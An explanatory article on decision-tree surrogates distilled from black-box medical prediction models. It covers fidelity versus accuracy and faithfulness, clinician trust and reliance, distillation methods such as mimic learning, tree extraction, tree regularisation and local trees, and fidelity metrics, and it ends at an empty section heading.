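# Clinician trust and tree-based surrogates of black-box medical predictors

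## What is a distilled surrogate, and what is it meant to do for clinicians?

A distilled surrogate is a simple model trained to reproduce the outputs of a complex one. In medicine, the complex model is usually a deep neural network or a large ensemble (many models whose outputs are combined) that predicts outcomes such as death, readmission or sudden decline. The surrogate is often a decision tree, a short flowchart of yes-or-no questions. Developers build these trees because clinicians can read them, and they hope that clinicians who can see the grounds for a prediction will make better use of it.

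A 64-year-old man is in intensive care a day after bowel surgery. A deep network uses his vital signs and laboratory results to estimate an 80% chance that he will deteriorate within eight hours, and it issues a warning. The doctor on duty has to decide whether to act. Beside the warning, the screen shows a small decision tree. The tree checks whether his respiratory rate is above 24 breaths a minute (it is 27) and then whether his systolic blood pressure is below 100 mmHg (it is 94), which puts him in the "high risk" group.

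The patient is invented, but alarms like this exist. A 2025 review, *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, counts early warning of deterioration among the most mature uses of AI in critical care. *MultiCardioNet* (2026) cites a neural network that predicted deterioration ten hours ahead from four vital signs, with an AUC of 0.814. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The closest real counterpart to the doctor's screen is a prototype that warns up to eight hours ahead, which Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues showed to 14 Australian intensive-care doctors and nurses in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026). Each alert came with a ranked list of three contributing factors rather than a tree. Few studies have shown clinicians a tree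 surrogate, so much of the evidence on decisions comes from other kinds of explanation or from people without medical training.

### From black box to tree

The deep network in the example is a black-box predictor, which means that a person cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, add that the output of such a model gives no clue to why the model produced it. A black-box model need not be secret. The engineers who built the network can inspect every number in it and still be unable to say why this man scored 80%.

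A decision tree is easier to follow because it predicts through a short series of tests, in which each result determines the next test (Blockeel, Devos and colleagues, 2023, *Decision trees*). Every path from the top question to a final box is an if-then rule, and every patient ends up in exactly one box. The man's rule is that if respiratory rate is above 24 and systolic pressure is below 100, then the patient is at high risk. A very deep tree loses much of this advantage.

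Distillation trains a surrogate on another model's outputs instead of on the recorded outcomes alone. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for querying explanations, includes a basic version of this method. The developer trains a neural network on the original records, then trains a tree at most three questions deep on the network's predicted labels. The tree learns what the network would predict, which may differ from what happened to the patients.

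A global surrogate covers all patients. Blockeel and colleagues define the goal as choosing the tree f that minimises d(f, g) + Ω(f), where g is the black box, d measures how far the two models disagree, and Ω grows with the complexity of the tree. A local surrogate makes the same trade-off but counts disagreement only near a single case. For the man in the example, a program would generate slightly altered copies of his data (respiratory rate 22, say, or pressure 105), obtain the network's prediction for each copy, and fit a tree to the results.

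The local tree applies only to this patient. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced the local method LIME, points out that features that matter across all cases may not matter in one local context, and vice versa. A doctor who learns from a local tree that breathing and blood pressure drove this alarm can't assume the same for the next patient.

### Explaining a model or replacing it

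The tree on a doctor's screen can explain a network that still makes the predictions. Yang, Ye and Xia (2022), in *Unbox the black-box for the medical explainable AI*, describe a tree that approximates a deep model of how symptoms affect response to treatment, so that clinical experts can judge whether the symptoms it relies on make sense. The review's 2021 preprint reports a working local example, Doctor XAI, which gave rule-based explanations for a model that predicted readmissions, diagnoses and medication orders.

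The other use of a surrogate is to replace the original model. In *Distilling Knowledge from Deep Networks with Applications to Healthcare Domain*, Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2015) trained deep networks on records of 398 patients with acute respiratory failure at a children's hospital, then trained trees on the probabilities that the networks produced. The trees could then predict death or long ventilation without the networks. However, a doctor can't always read a tree-based surrogate at the bedside. These were boosted trees, which add together the outputs of many small trees, and Blockeel and colleagues note that ensembles give up some interpretability.

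Different errors matter for the two uses. When the tree explains a working network, any mismatch between them gives the doctor a false account of a prediction she is about to act on. Once the tree has replaced the network, what matters is whether it is right about patients. Some work falls between the two uses. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in HFpEF* (2026) fitted three-level trees to models that estimate how much individual heart-failure patients gain from a treatment, and offers the trees as rules for bedside use. The trees agreed with the models for 77.6% to 82.3% of patients across four trials, so a doctor who used a tree to explain the model would get a wrong account of it for about one patient in five. The tree may be better or worse than the model as a bedside rule for those patients, but the agreement rate can't show which.

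### Fidelity, accuracy and the reasons behind a prediction

Fidelity is the share of patients x for whom the surrogate tree's output matches that of the network it imitates, f(x) = g(x). Accuracy is the share for whom a model's output matches the real outcome y, which for the tree means f(x) = y. Each only loosely constrains the other. If the network is right about 80 patients in 100 and the tree matches it on 90, the tree may be right about anywhere from 70 to 90. It is right about 70 if the network was correct in all ten cases where they disagree, and 90 if the tree was. In the man's case, the tree and the network agree. If the doctor does nothing and he is stable at ten the next morning, the tree matched the network but both were wrong.

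An explanation is faithful if it gives the reasons the model actually used. Suppose the network's score depended mostly on how many blood tests the night staff had ordered, which reflects how worried they were. Patients with many tests also tend to breathe fast and have low blood pressure, so a tree built on breathing and blood pressure can reach the same verdict for different reasons. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece from language processing, traces the use of fidelity as a test of faithfulness to the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason the same way. The blood-test example contradicts that assumption. Any disagreement shows that the tree misdescribes the network somewhere, but the tree may still have the wrong reasons when the two agree.

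Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to its reader. Any intensive-care doctor would look first at fast breathing and low blood pressure, so this tree is highly plausible, however the network reached its prediction. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may lead users to believe the model follows reasoning that it does not. Jacovi and Goldberg think such an explanation may be the worst kind when someone acts on the supposed reasoning, and they give the example of a judge reading a prediction of reoffending.

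Explanation correctness means that what an explanation says about the patient is clinically true. The term comes from *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), in which three radiologists rated the correctness of text and heat-map explanations of chest X-ray findings on a seven-point scale. An explanation can be faithful to the model without being correct, and vice versa. Suppose a slipped sensor records 27 breaths a minute when the man is really taking 16. If the network used the 27 and the tree reports it, the explanation is faithful but untrue of the patient. If he really is breathing 27 times a minute but the network relied on the blood tests, a tree that cites his breathing rate is correct about him but unfaithful to the network.

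The doctor can count the patient's breaths and tell whether the tree convinces her, but she cannot see whether it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge this would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. *Evaluating Explainability* (2026), a framework for medical imaging, treats "fidelity" and "faithfulness" as the same thing, so a claim of high fidelity may mean that the tree matches the model's outputs or that it matches the model's reasons.

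### Trust, reliance and four outcomes

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish trust, an attitude people report, from reliance, which is what they do with advice. A doctor may distrust the alarm but follow it because she is covering twenty beds, or she may rate it highly and still override it tonight. For yes-or-no advice, reliance is measured by whether the person accepts or overrides it. For numerical advice, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. If the doctor first puts the man's risk at 20%, sees the network's estimate of 80%, and settles on 50%, her weight of advice is 0.5.

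Whether reliance is good depends on the advice:

| | Doctor accepts | Doctor overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning is right** | Good decision: treatment starts early | Under-reliance: the decline goes untreated |
| **Warning is wrong** | Over-reliance: needless tests or treatment | Good decision: the patient is left in peace |

A doctor who trusts the model more accepts more of its right warnings and more of its wrong ones. Suppose 40 warnings in 100 are right and she accepts half of each kind. She then makes 50 good decisions, accepting 20 right warnings and overriding 30 wrong ones. If a tree reassures her and she accepts 70% of both kinds, the total falls to 46 (28 plus 18). If the tree instead helps her tell the warnings apart, so that she accepts 70% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, the total rises to 70 (28 plus 42). If a share p of warnings is right, and she accepts a share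 r of the right ones and w of the wrong ones, her share of good decisions is pr + (1 − p)(1 − w). An explanation helps by raising r or lowering w, but one that raises both may do harm.

Counting all errors equally is too simple, because a missed decline can kill a patient, while an unneeded check takes only minutes. A hospital might sensibly accept a lot of over-reliance that leads only to unneeded checks. Still, clinicians override many alarms. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, followed a deep-learning alarm on the general wards of a Korean hospital where responding was optional. Staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours in 48.4% of the 2,906 admissions that triggered it. Among the rest, 2.07% had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 1.06% of those who got a response.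 The patients were not randomised, so the difference may partly reflect which patients got a response. About 98% of the admissions without a response had no ward arrest, though arrest is only one form of deterioration.

The table is also hard to fill in from ward data, because when a doctor acts and the patient stays well, no one can tell from the record whether the warning was wrong or the treatment worked. Experiments avoid this problem by setting in advance whether each recommendation is correct. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot mainly with nurses, did this for 21 fictional patients and recorded acceptance and trust separately.

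### The hoped-for chain

The case for showing doctors a tree is that a faithful tree lets them understand the model, understanding leads them to trust it where it deserves trust, and well-placed trust leads them to accept its correct warnings and override its wrong ones. Yang and colleagues express this hope in the words of a user, "I understand, therefore I trust". A fuller version guided a large US defence research programme on explainable AI. According to Zhang, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI*, the programme's framework assumes that a good explanation produces trust and that a better mental model of the system leads to appropriate use. The programme ran 11 user studies with about 12,700 participants. Most users liked the explanations, but many faced too much information, and the explanations did not improve performance on easy tasks.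 The work leaned towards object recognition, a very different task from responding to a ward alarm.

Each link can fail on its own. The first depends on the surrogate's size. In a 2021 preprint, Yang's group requires a surrogate to describe the black box accurately, but warns that clinicians may not understand one that is too complicated. The second link can lead to less trust, though it is often misread as a promise of more. If a faithful tree showed a doctor that the network was counting blood tests, she should trust the network less. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a 2024 systematic review, found three studies of explanations for tabular data, the kind a vital-signs tree uses. All three linked explanations to higher trust among clinicians, and the researchers in two of them cautioned that badly used explanations can produce too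 much trust or too little.

On the third link, trust ratings are a poor stand-in for decisions. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, 28 of 57 studies reported higher trust, confidence or willingness to use a system, while 11 reported a favourable change in what clinicians did. Part of that gap may only reflect what researchers chose to measure. In a 2024 telehealth experiment, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, the AI support improved accuracy, but clinicians reported less trust when they saw how much each feature contributed (4.62 on average) than when they saw a conventional clinical score (4.95). *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), which looks at AI-advised decisions more widely, concludes that explanations have rarely led people to agree with an AI when it is right and disagree when it is wrong.

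Even if a surrogate improved clinicians' decisions, that would not prove that it represents the black-box model accurately. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to accept the answers that came with sensible-looking explanations, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the explanations reflected how the system worked.

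## How is a complex clinical model turned into trees?

Every method for turning a black-box predictor into trees follows the same basic steps. The developer collects real or synthetic patient records, runs the model on them, and fits trees to the model's outputs. The methods differ in where the records come from, whether the trees copy the model's classifications or its probabilities, and whether the developer may retrain the model to make it easier to copy. These choices largely determine the size of the trees, and therefore whether a doctor could read them. Researchers have tested the methods almost entirely on stored patient records, so the results measure how well the trees imitate the model and make predictions, rather than how they affect clinicians' decisions.

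### From TREPAN to soft labels

The idea dates from 1996, when Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree to mimic a trained neural network. In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues take their definition of fidelity from the 1996 paper and point out that Craven and Shavlik built the tree without changing the network.

Another line of work began with model compression, which trains a small model to perform like a large one. Cristian Bucilă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil described it in 2006. Che and colleagues trace their method back to it through a 2014 finding that shallow networks can learn to copy deep ones and a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean on distilling the knowledge in a network. Compression was meant to make models small and fast, not to explain them or make them readable, and much of the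 clinical work has inherited that priority.

Distillation usually trains the tree on soft labels, which are the model's predicted probabilities, rather than hard labels, which are its final classifications. With a 50% cut-off, a network that gives one patient 51% and another 97% labels both "high risk", so a tree trained on hard labels can't learn the difference. A setting called the temperature can also widen the differences among near-certain cases, as Li, Li and colleagues (2020) explain in *TNT*, a framework that transfers knowledge between trees and networks. For a yes-or-no outcome, the softened probability is 1/(1 + e^(−z/T)), where z is the network's raw score and T is the temperature. Raw scores of 3.9 and 2.2 give 98% and 90% at T = 1, but 79% and 68% at T = 3.

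### Mimic learning

Che and colleagues call their method mimic learning. The developer first trains a deep network on patients' records and outcomes. The network gives each patient's record xᵢ a probability pᵢ, and the developer fits boosted regression trees F to these probabilities by minimising the sum of (pᵢ − F(xᵢ))². Boosting adds the trees one at a time, fitting each to the error left by the earlier ones. If the network gives a child an 80% risk of death and the trees so far add up to 50%, the next tree is fitted to the missing 30 percentage points. Che and colleagues added only a tenth of each tree's correction, so a tree that predicted this gap exactly would raise the total to 53%. They allowed up to 100 trees, each at most three questions deep.

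The researchers also tried adding a stage between the network and the trees. They trained a logistic regression to predict the real outcomes from the values in the network's last hidden layer, then trained the trees to match the regression's probabilities instead of the network's.

The test data came from 398 children in intensive care at Children's Hospital Los Angeles, 80 of whom died within 60 days. Each child had 109 inputs, mostly daily measurements from the first four days of ventilation. Che and colleagues ran five rounds of five-fold cross-validation, so each test set included about 80 children, about 16 of whom died. The table gives the AUC for predicting death. An LSTM is a network that processes the daily measurements in order, and an autoencoder is a network that first learns to reconstruct its inputs.

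| Model | What it learned from | Mortality AUC (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Single tree | Outcomes | 0.597 (0.081) |
| Boosted trees | Outcomes | 0.723 (0.065) |
| Autoencoder with logistic regression | Outcomes | 0.746 (0.068) |
| LSTM network | Outcomes | 0.773 (0.062) |
| Boosted mimic of the LSTM | LSTM's probabilities | 0.767 (0.059) |
| Boosted mimic of the autoencoder with logistic regression | That model's probabilities | 0.779 (0.066) |
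| Single-tree mimics of six models | Each model's probabilities | 0.668 to 0.714 (0.068 to 0.087) |

One mimic scored higher than the best network (0.779 against 0.773), but it copied a different, weaker model, and a gap of 0.006 means little with 16 deaths in a test set. The comparison between the two kinds of boosted trees is more informative. All six boosted mimics scored higher than boosted trees trained on outcomes, by 0.015 to 0.056, which suggests that a network's probabilities can be better training material than records of who died. This is still tentative, because the gains are smaller than the standard deviations and the pattern was less consistent on the other task, which concerned time on the ventilator. On that task, the best mimic scored 0.786, against 0.763 for boosted trees trained on outcomes, but the mimic of the LSTM scored 0.736, well below the LSTM itself (0.772).

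Che and colleagues tested how well the mimics predicted the children's outcomes but did not report how often a mimic's predictions matched its network's. Their results are therefore evidence about how well a mimic can replace the network, and much weaker evidence about how well it explains the network. The later conference version, *Interpretable Deep Models for ICU Outcome Prediction* (2017), nonetheless presents the method as a way to give clinicians interpretable models.

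### Why the accurate mimic is hard to read

To calculate one child's score from the best mimic by hand, a doctor would have to follow a path through each of up to 100 trees, answering up to 300 questions in all, and add up the results. Che and colleagues printed the most important of these trees, which first checks the lung injury score on the first day and then airway pressure or blood oxygen. This tree is easy to follow, but it gives only part of the child's score.

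A single tree gives each patient one path, but the single-tree mimics were less accurate on mortality, scoring 0.02 to 0.09 below the boosted mimics of the same models. The single trees were also large, because Che and colleagues kept splitting until all the children in each leaf had the same target value. A network gives almost every child a slightly different probability, so a tree trained on about 318 children would have close to one leaf per child, and some paths would be at least nine questions long. The experiment shows that one very large tree did worse than 100 small ones. It didn't test the short tree that a doctor might want, which could have done better or worse.

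The single tree did gain from distillation, with its AUC rising from 0.597 when trained on outcomes to about 0.7. Part of that gain may be an artefact, because a tree split to purity on outcomes predicts only "died" or "survived". It can't rank the children within each group, which lowers its AUC. The same tree grown on probabilities can rank nearly everyone.

Li and colleagues describe the same limit in earlier attempts to distil networks into a single soft decision tree, in which each question sends a patient down both branches, with a probability for each. The limited capacity of one such tree held back its performance, so researchers moved to boosted trees. A 2026 breast-cancer study, *A Robustness-Oriented Quantum–Classical Hybrid Machine Learning Pipeline for Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, trained boosted trees to copy a quantum classifier, but then needed SHAP, a method that divides a prediction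 among the input features, to explain the boosted trees. The study warns that the resulting explanations can be biased wherever the copy and the original have different boundaries between classes.

### Extracting one tree with invented patients

Bastani, Bastani and Kim, in *Interpreting Predictive Models for Human-in-the-Loop Analytics*, keep the single tree and address one cause of its weakness, which is that each split leaves fewer patients for choosing the next. They had data on 578 patients from one healthcare provider and used 70% of them, about 405, for training. After five rounds of even splits, each group would contain about 13 patients, far too few to choose the next question reliably. But a black-box model can make a prediction for any patient, real or invented, so the developer can generate as many training cases as the tree needs.

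Their algorithm takes a model f, a maximum tree size k and a number n of new patients per leaf:

1. Fit a distribution P to the features of the real patients. Bastani and colleagues use a mixture of Gaussians, a blend of several bell-shaped clusters.
2. Start with a single leaf that gives the model's most common verdict.
3. For each leaf, draw n new patients from P who meet every condition on the path to that leaf, and ask f for its verdict on each.
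4. Find the question "is feature i at most t?" that best separates the verdicts in each leaf, and split the leaf with the most to gain.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the new leaves until the tree reaches size k or no leaf has anything left to separate.

The gain in step 4 is the fall in Gini impurity, 1 − Σ p_y², where p_y is the share of patients with verdict y. Suppose the model classifies half the patients in a leaf as high risk. The impurity is 1 − 0.5² − 0.5² = 0.5. A question that divides them into two equal groups, one 90% high risk and the other 10%, lowers the average impurity to 0.18, for a gain of 0.32. When the groups differ in size, the average weights each by its share of the leaf's patients. The gain does not depend on how many patients reach the leaf, so the algorithm may use a question to split a rare group while a common one remains mixed.

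Step 3 works because the features within each Gaussian cluster are independent. If a path requires age over 50, the program can draw ages directly from the part of the bell curve above 50, without generating thousands of younger patients and throwing them away. But because of this independence, a mixture with too few clusters may produce combinations of features that no real patient has, and part of the tree's limited size will be taken up by describing how the model treats them.

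Bastani and colleagues applied the algorithm to a random forest (an ensemble of trees that vote) that predicted diabetes with an AUC of 0.84. An ordinary tree trained on outcomes reached 0.70. With 1,000 new patients per node, the extracted tree matched the forest better than a conventional tree of the same size, at every size they tried. Three physicians who read the extracted tree spotted a flaw in the underlying data.

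The paper proves that the extracted tree converges to the exact tree T\*, which is the tree of the same size that the algorithm would grow with unlimited invented patients. For any ε and δ above zero, there is a sample size n for which the extracted tree agrees with T\* on at least a share 1 − ε of patients, with probability at least 1 − δ. Enough sampling can therefore make the error from having too little data as small as desired, but T\* itself may still differ from the forest. If the best the algorithm can do with eight leaves is to match the forest on 75% of patients, more sampling brings the extracted tree closer to an eight-leaf tree that disagrees with the forest on one patient in four. The theorem also covers patients drawn from P, not patients from a clinic, and the proof doesn't specify how large n has to be.

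A separate theorem covers agreement with the black box itself. When all d features are yes-or-no, a tree deep enough to test every one of them will reproduce the model exactly, given enough samples and a clear gap between the best and second-best split at each step. Such a tree has about 2^d leaves. The diabetes data had 382 features, which would mean roughly 10^115 leaves if all of them were yes-or-no, while users in the same project struggled with trees of more than 32 leaves.

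### Training the network to be easy to imitate

TREPAN, mimic learning and Bastani's algorithm all accept the model as they find it. Wu and colleagues start from the observation that many different networks can predict about equally well, and that some of them may be much easier to imitate than others. Their method, tree regularisation, looks for those while the network is still in training. It chooses the network's weights W to minimise

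Σ loss(yₙ, ŷₙ) + λΩ(W),

where the first part measures prediction errors and Ω(W) measures how complicated a tree has to be to copy the network. To compute Ω, the program runs the network on the training patients, turns its outputs into yes-or-no verdicts, fits a decision tree to them, and counts how many questions the tree asks of an average patient. If 80% of patients reach a leaf after two questions and the rest after seven, Ω is 3. A higher λ makes the network give up more accuracy for a shorter tree.

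Networks learn by gradient descent, which requires calculating how a tiny change in the weights affects the total. A decision tree changes in jumps, however, so Ω has no usable gradient. Wu and colleagues therefore train a small helper network to estimate Ω from the weights, using examples of weights whose true path length they have measured. Its estimates change smoothly, so the main network can learn from them. Refitting the helper every 25 passes through the data added only about 4% to training time on a speech-recognition task.

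Tree regularisation was tested on 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis and 53,236 patients with HIV. For sepsis, the networks used 35 vital signs and laboratory results to predict five outcomes hour by hour, including death in hospital and mechanical ventilation. When the tree copying the network used an average of 2 to 10 questions per prediction, tree-regularised networks had AUCs 0.05 to 0.1 higher than the alternatives, which included networks trained with standard penalties. For predicting a dangerously low immune-cell count in HIV, the advantage was 0.03 to 0.15 at 10 to 15 questions. For predicting whether patients would struggle to take their HIV drugs as directed, it was 0.03 to 0.05 at 19 to 25 questions. Every method did poorly on this last task with shorter trees.

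These AUCs are for the networks, not the trees. The final trees' predictions matched their networks' on 81% of test cases for death in hospital, 88% to 93% for the other sepsis outcomes, and 84% to 93% for HIV. So even with a network trained to be easy to copy, the tree's prediction differed in about one in five cases for death in hospital, the outcome that matters most. Wu and colleagues also count a tree as small enough to work through by hand if a prediction takes up to 25 questions on average, which seems like a lot for a doctor in the middle of a shift. The one sepsis specialist they consulted did find the trees helpful in judging whether he would trust the network.

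In an artificial test with a known rule, seven of ten training runs from different starting points produced trees with the same structure, and the others were close. This consistency matters because a tree that changes with every run is hard to accept as an explanation. The main practical limit is that tree regularisation requires control over training, so a hospital that buys a finished model can't use it.

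### Trees around a single patient

A local tree only has to match the model near one patient. *Why did AI get this one wrong?* (Parimbelli, Buonocore and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for building one, AraucanaXAI, and tries it in situations such as a physician disagreeing with the model. The package's example code, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, selects the 150 training patients most similar to the one in question and adds 100 synthetic ones. It creates these with SMOTE, which picks a point between two similar real patients. For example, a synthetic patient halfway between two patients with respiratory rates of 22 and 28 would have a rate of 25. The code then runs the model on all of these patients and fits a tree at most three questions deep to the predictions.

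A tree can have an advantage over LIME, which usually fits a weighted sum of features, because risk often doesn't move in just one direction as a feature increases. Very low and very high temperatures can both be dangerous, but near a patient whose risk changes direction in this way, a weighted sum has to treat a rising temperature as either raising risk or lowering it. A tree can split on temperature twice and so separate both extremes from the safer middle. *CORTEX* (2025), which introduces a newer method for extracting rules and trees, credits AraucanaXAI with high fidelity in comparisons with LIME and SHAP. However, the example settings let a leaf contain a single case, so a rule on the doctor's screen might rest on one patient, possibly a synthetic one.

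Medical histories are harder to vary than vital signs because they are sequences of visits, each with its own list of diagnosis codes. *Doctor XAI* (Panigutti, Perotti and Pedreschi, 2020) presents a method designed for such data and uses it to explain Doctor AI, a recurrent network that predicts a patient's next diagnoses. The method is one of the few tree-based ones that researchers have since tested with healthcare providers.

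The program first finds the k most similar patients. It judges similarity by the hierarchy of ICD-9, a standard list of diagnosis codes, in which a broken hand and a broken wrist sit close together and food poisoning lies far from both. For two codes it computes

2D / (a + b + 2D),

where D is the number of steps from the top of the hierarchy down to the lowest category that contains both codes, and a and b are the steps from that category down to each code. Two codes one step below a category at D = 2 score 4/6, or 0.67, and codes that share nothing but the top of the hierarchy score 0. From these scores the program works out the distance between visits, and then between whole histories.

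It then alters those neighbours by picking one code at random and removing every related code from the history. If it picks a mixed acid-base disorder, for instance, it deletes all disorders of fluid, electrolyte and acid-base balance from every visit. Doctor AI predicts the next diagnoses for each altered history, and a decision tree learns to reproduce the predictions. The method alters the neighbours rather than the patient because variations on one patient might all receive the same prediction, which would leave the tree with nothing to learn.

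An ordinary tree can't take a sequence as input, so the program turns each code into a number that reflects when it appeared. A code gets 0.5 for appearing in the last visit, 0.25 for the one before, 0.125 for the one before that, and so on, and these values are added if the code recurs. A test such as "code 584.5 is above 0.12" then means that the diagnosis appeared in the last three visits.

The explanation consists of all the conditions on the patient's path through this local tree, from the top question to her leaf, joined by "and". The doctor therefore sees only the rule that applies to this patient, not the tree's other branches.

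Panigutti and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from Boston. They measured fidelity on held-out altered histories with an F1 score, which accounts for both missed diagnoses and wrongly added ones. Fidelity averaged 0.89 with 10 neighbours, 0.85 with 30 and 0.79 with 50. The rules also grew longer with more neighbours, because the tree had to copy more of the network. Trees trained only on the real neighbours did worse, scoring 0.81 with 10 neighbours.

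The reported scores for how well the trees reproduced the network's prediction for the patient herself are near 1.00, but even a poor match scores high on this measure. The network picked 10 of 272 groups of diagnoses, and the score counts agreement on all 272, including those that neither model picked. A tree that picked ten groups the network didn't pick would still score 0.93. One set of trees got that score with 50 real neighbours, when its fidelity was 0.12.

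The network was not a strong predictor on these data either. Its top ten predictions included 35% of the next diagnoses, compared with 38% for a list of the patient's most frequent past diagnoses. Panigutti and colleagues were testing the explanations, not the network, so this doesn't count against their method. But a doctor could receive a faithful explanation of a model she would do better not to use.

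### Distillation in 2025 and 2026

Fitting one short tree to a model's outputs remains common. The three-level trees in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in HFpEF* captured 54% to 67% of the variation in the estimated benefits they were fitted to. Some loss is unavoidable because a three-level tree has at most eight leaves and can give at most eight different estimates. A late-2025 study, *Enhanced machine learning and hybrid ensemble approaches for Coronary Heart Disease prediction*, fitted a tree to an ensemble, and the tree's first split was on physical activity. The study states that the tree "enhances clinician trust", but fitting a tree to a model does not measure clinicians' trust.

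The same method can also be used to copy clinicians' judgments. *Differential Diagnosis of Parotid Tumors on Ultrasound* (2026) trained a separate tree on each examiner's classifications of tumors as benign or malignant, to show the rules that different doctors seemed to follow. It compared each tree's output with the examiner's labels to measure fidelity, and with the tissue diagnosis to measure accuracy.

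Newer work distils tabular foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on huge numbers of tables, many of them synthetic. A hospital can use such a model without retraining it. It supplies labelled records from its own patients along with the new case, and the model predicts from that context. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), the report on one such model, lists studies that used the TabPFN family for stroke diagnosis and for predicting blood levels of the antibiotic vancomycin. These models are black-box predictors, and *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), which looks for structure inside one, notes that little is understood about how they compute predictions.

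*Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) copied six of these models into boosted trees and small networks on 19 health datasets. This raises a problem that is less acute with Che's networks. A foundation model takes the labelled patients as input when it predicts, so if a developer has it label one of those same patients, the answer is already in its input, and its soft labels nearly match the recorded outcomes. To avoid this, the developer divides the patients into five groups and has the model label each group using only the other four. In a companion study on 153 datasets from many fields, *Pocket Foundation Models* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026), a model on a five-class task typically put more than 99.9% of its probability on the right class for cases whose labels were in its input, but spread it over two or three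 classes for other cases.

On the 16 health datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, one family of boosted trees kept 98.8% to 99.6% of the original models' AUC, averaging about 0.862 to 0.865. This ratio is a poor test of copying, because plain logistic regression, which learned nothing from the foundation models, averaged 0.857, or 98.5% of the 0.870 that one of them scored. The copied trees' improvement over boosted trees trained on outcomes (0.853) was real but small.

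The main purpose of distillation was speed. The distilled trees took about 7 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 187 milliseconds for the fastest foundation model on specialised hardware. The surrogates are too large to be read usefully, since each had up to 300 trees of depth six, with as many as 19,200 leaves in total. The trees in mimic learning were simpler, with only three questions each.

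The foundation model also has to be accurate enough to be worth copying. In the companion study, distilled trees beat a strong boosted-tree baseline by an average of 0.011 AUC on datasets with 21 features or fewer, but by only 0.001 on those with more. On one dataset with 1,558 features, the foundation model was slightly worse than the baseline, and its distilled copy was worse still. Those datasets were not specifically clinical, but *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) found a similar weakness on two large intensive-care databases. Boosted trees trained directly on outcomes beat the foundation model TabPFN-3 0.819 to 0.792 on MIMIC and 0.792 to 0.759 on eICU. A developer with data like these would have little reason to distil for accuracy.

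Some researchers distil into something other than trees. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses a foundation model to decide which features a readable additive model should combine. (An additive model sums a separate curve for each feature, plus a few joint effects.)

Language models can also help build trees. In *From Prompts to Trees* (2026), a language model proposes individual rules, and a statistical procedure arranges them into a tree using a handful of labelled cases. The method is not specific to medicine. The rules may be wrong if the language model knows little about the subject, and any biases it has carry over to the tree. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026) applies a related idea to clinical decision rules, and *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) uses language models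 to build checklist-style scores that staff could use at the bedside.

These projects are distillation only in a loose sense. Che's trees copied a network's probability for each child, so anyone with both models could count how often they disagreed. A tree written with a language model's help draws on general medical knowledge and need not match any particular predictor's outputs. Its developers can measure its accuracy on patients, but they may have no original model to test its fidelity against.

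## How well do the trees match the model, and what can a fidelity score hide?

Developers can measure fidelity without knowing what happened to any patient, by running the model and the tree on the same records and comparing the outputs. They should use records kept out of the tree's training, because a tree with enough splits can match almost any model on the records it was trained on. Different ways of comparing the outputs can also give very different impressions of the same tree. The evidence comes almost entirely from computer experiments on stored data, with no clinicians making decisions.

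### Three ways to score a match

Let g(x) be the model's output for patient x, f(x) the tree's output, and N the number of patients. If the outputs are labels such as "high risk", fidelity is the share that match:

(1/N) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = g(xᵢ)],

where 1[…] equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the outputs are probabilities, the usual measure is the mean squared error,

(1/N) Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))²,

for which 0 is perfect. Many papers rescale this to R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the tree reproduces. R² is 1 − Σ(f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² / Σ(g(xᵢ) − ḡ)², where ḡ is the model's average output.

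The third measure is the tree's AUC, calculated with the model's labels as the truth. This is the chance that the tree gives a higher score to a random patient the model flags than to a random patient it doesn't. Bastani and colleagues use AUC for yes-or-no models, agreement between labels for models with more than two classes, and squared error for numerical predictions.

The choice of fidelity measure matters most when alarms are rare. Suppose a model flags 50 of 1,000 patients. A tree that flags nobody matches the model on the other 950, so its fidelity is 95%, yet it misses every alarm. Its AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing, because it gives every patient the same score.

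AUC also has a weakness, because it depends only on how the patients are ranked. If a tree's probabilities were half the model's, its AUC would be 1, but with an alarm threshold of 50% it would raise no alarm for a patient the model put at 98%. Squared error would reflect the gap, but it doesn't depend on the threshold. If the model gives a patient 52% and the tree gives 48%, the squared error is 0.0016, although only the model raises the alarm. If they give 95% and 65%, the error is about 56 times as large, but both raise the alarm.

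### What clinical studies report

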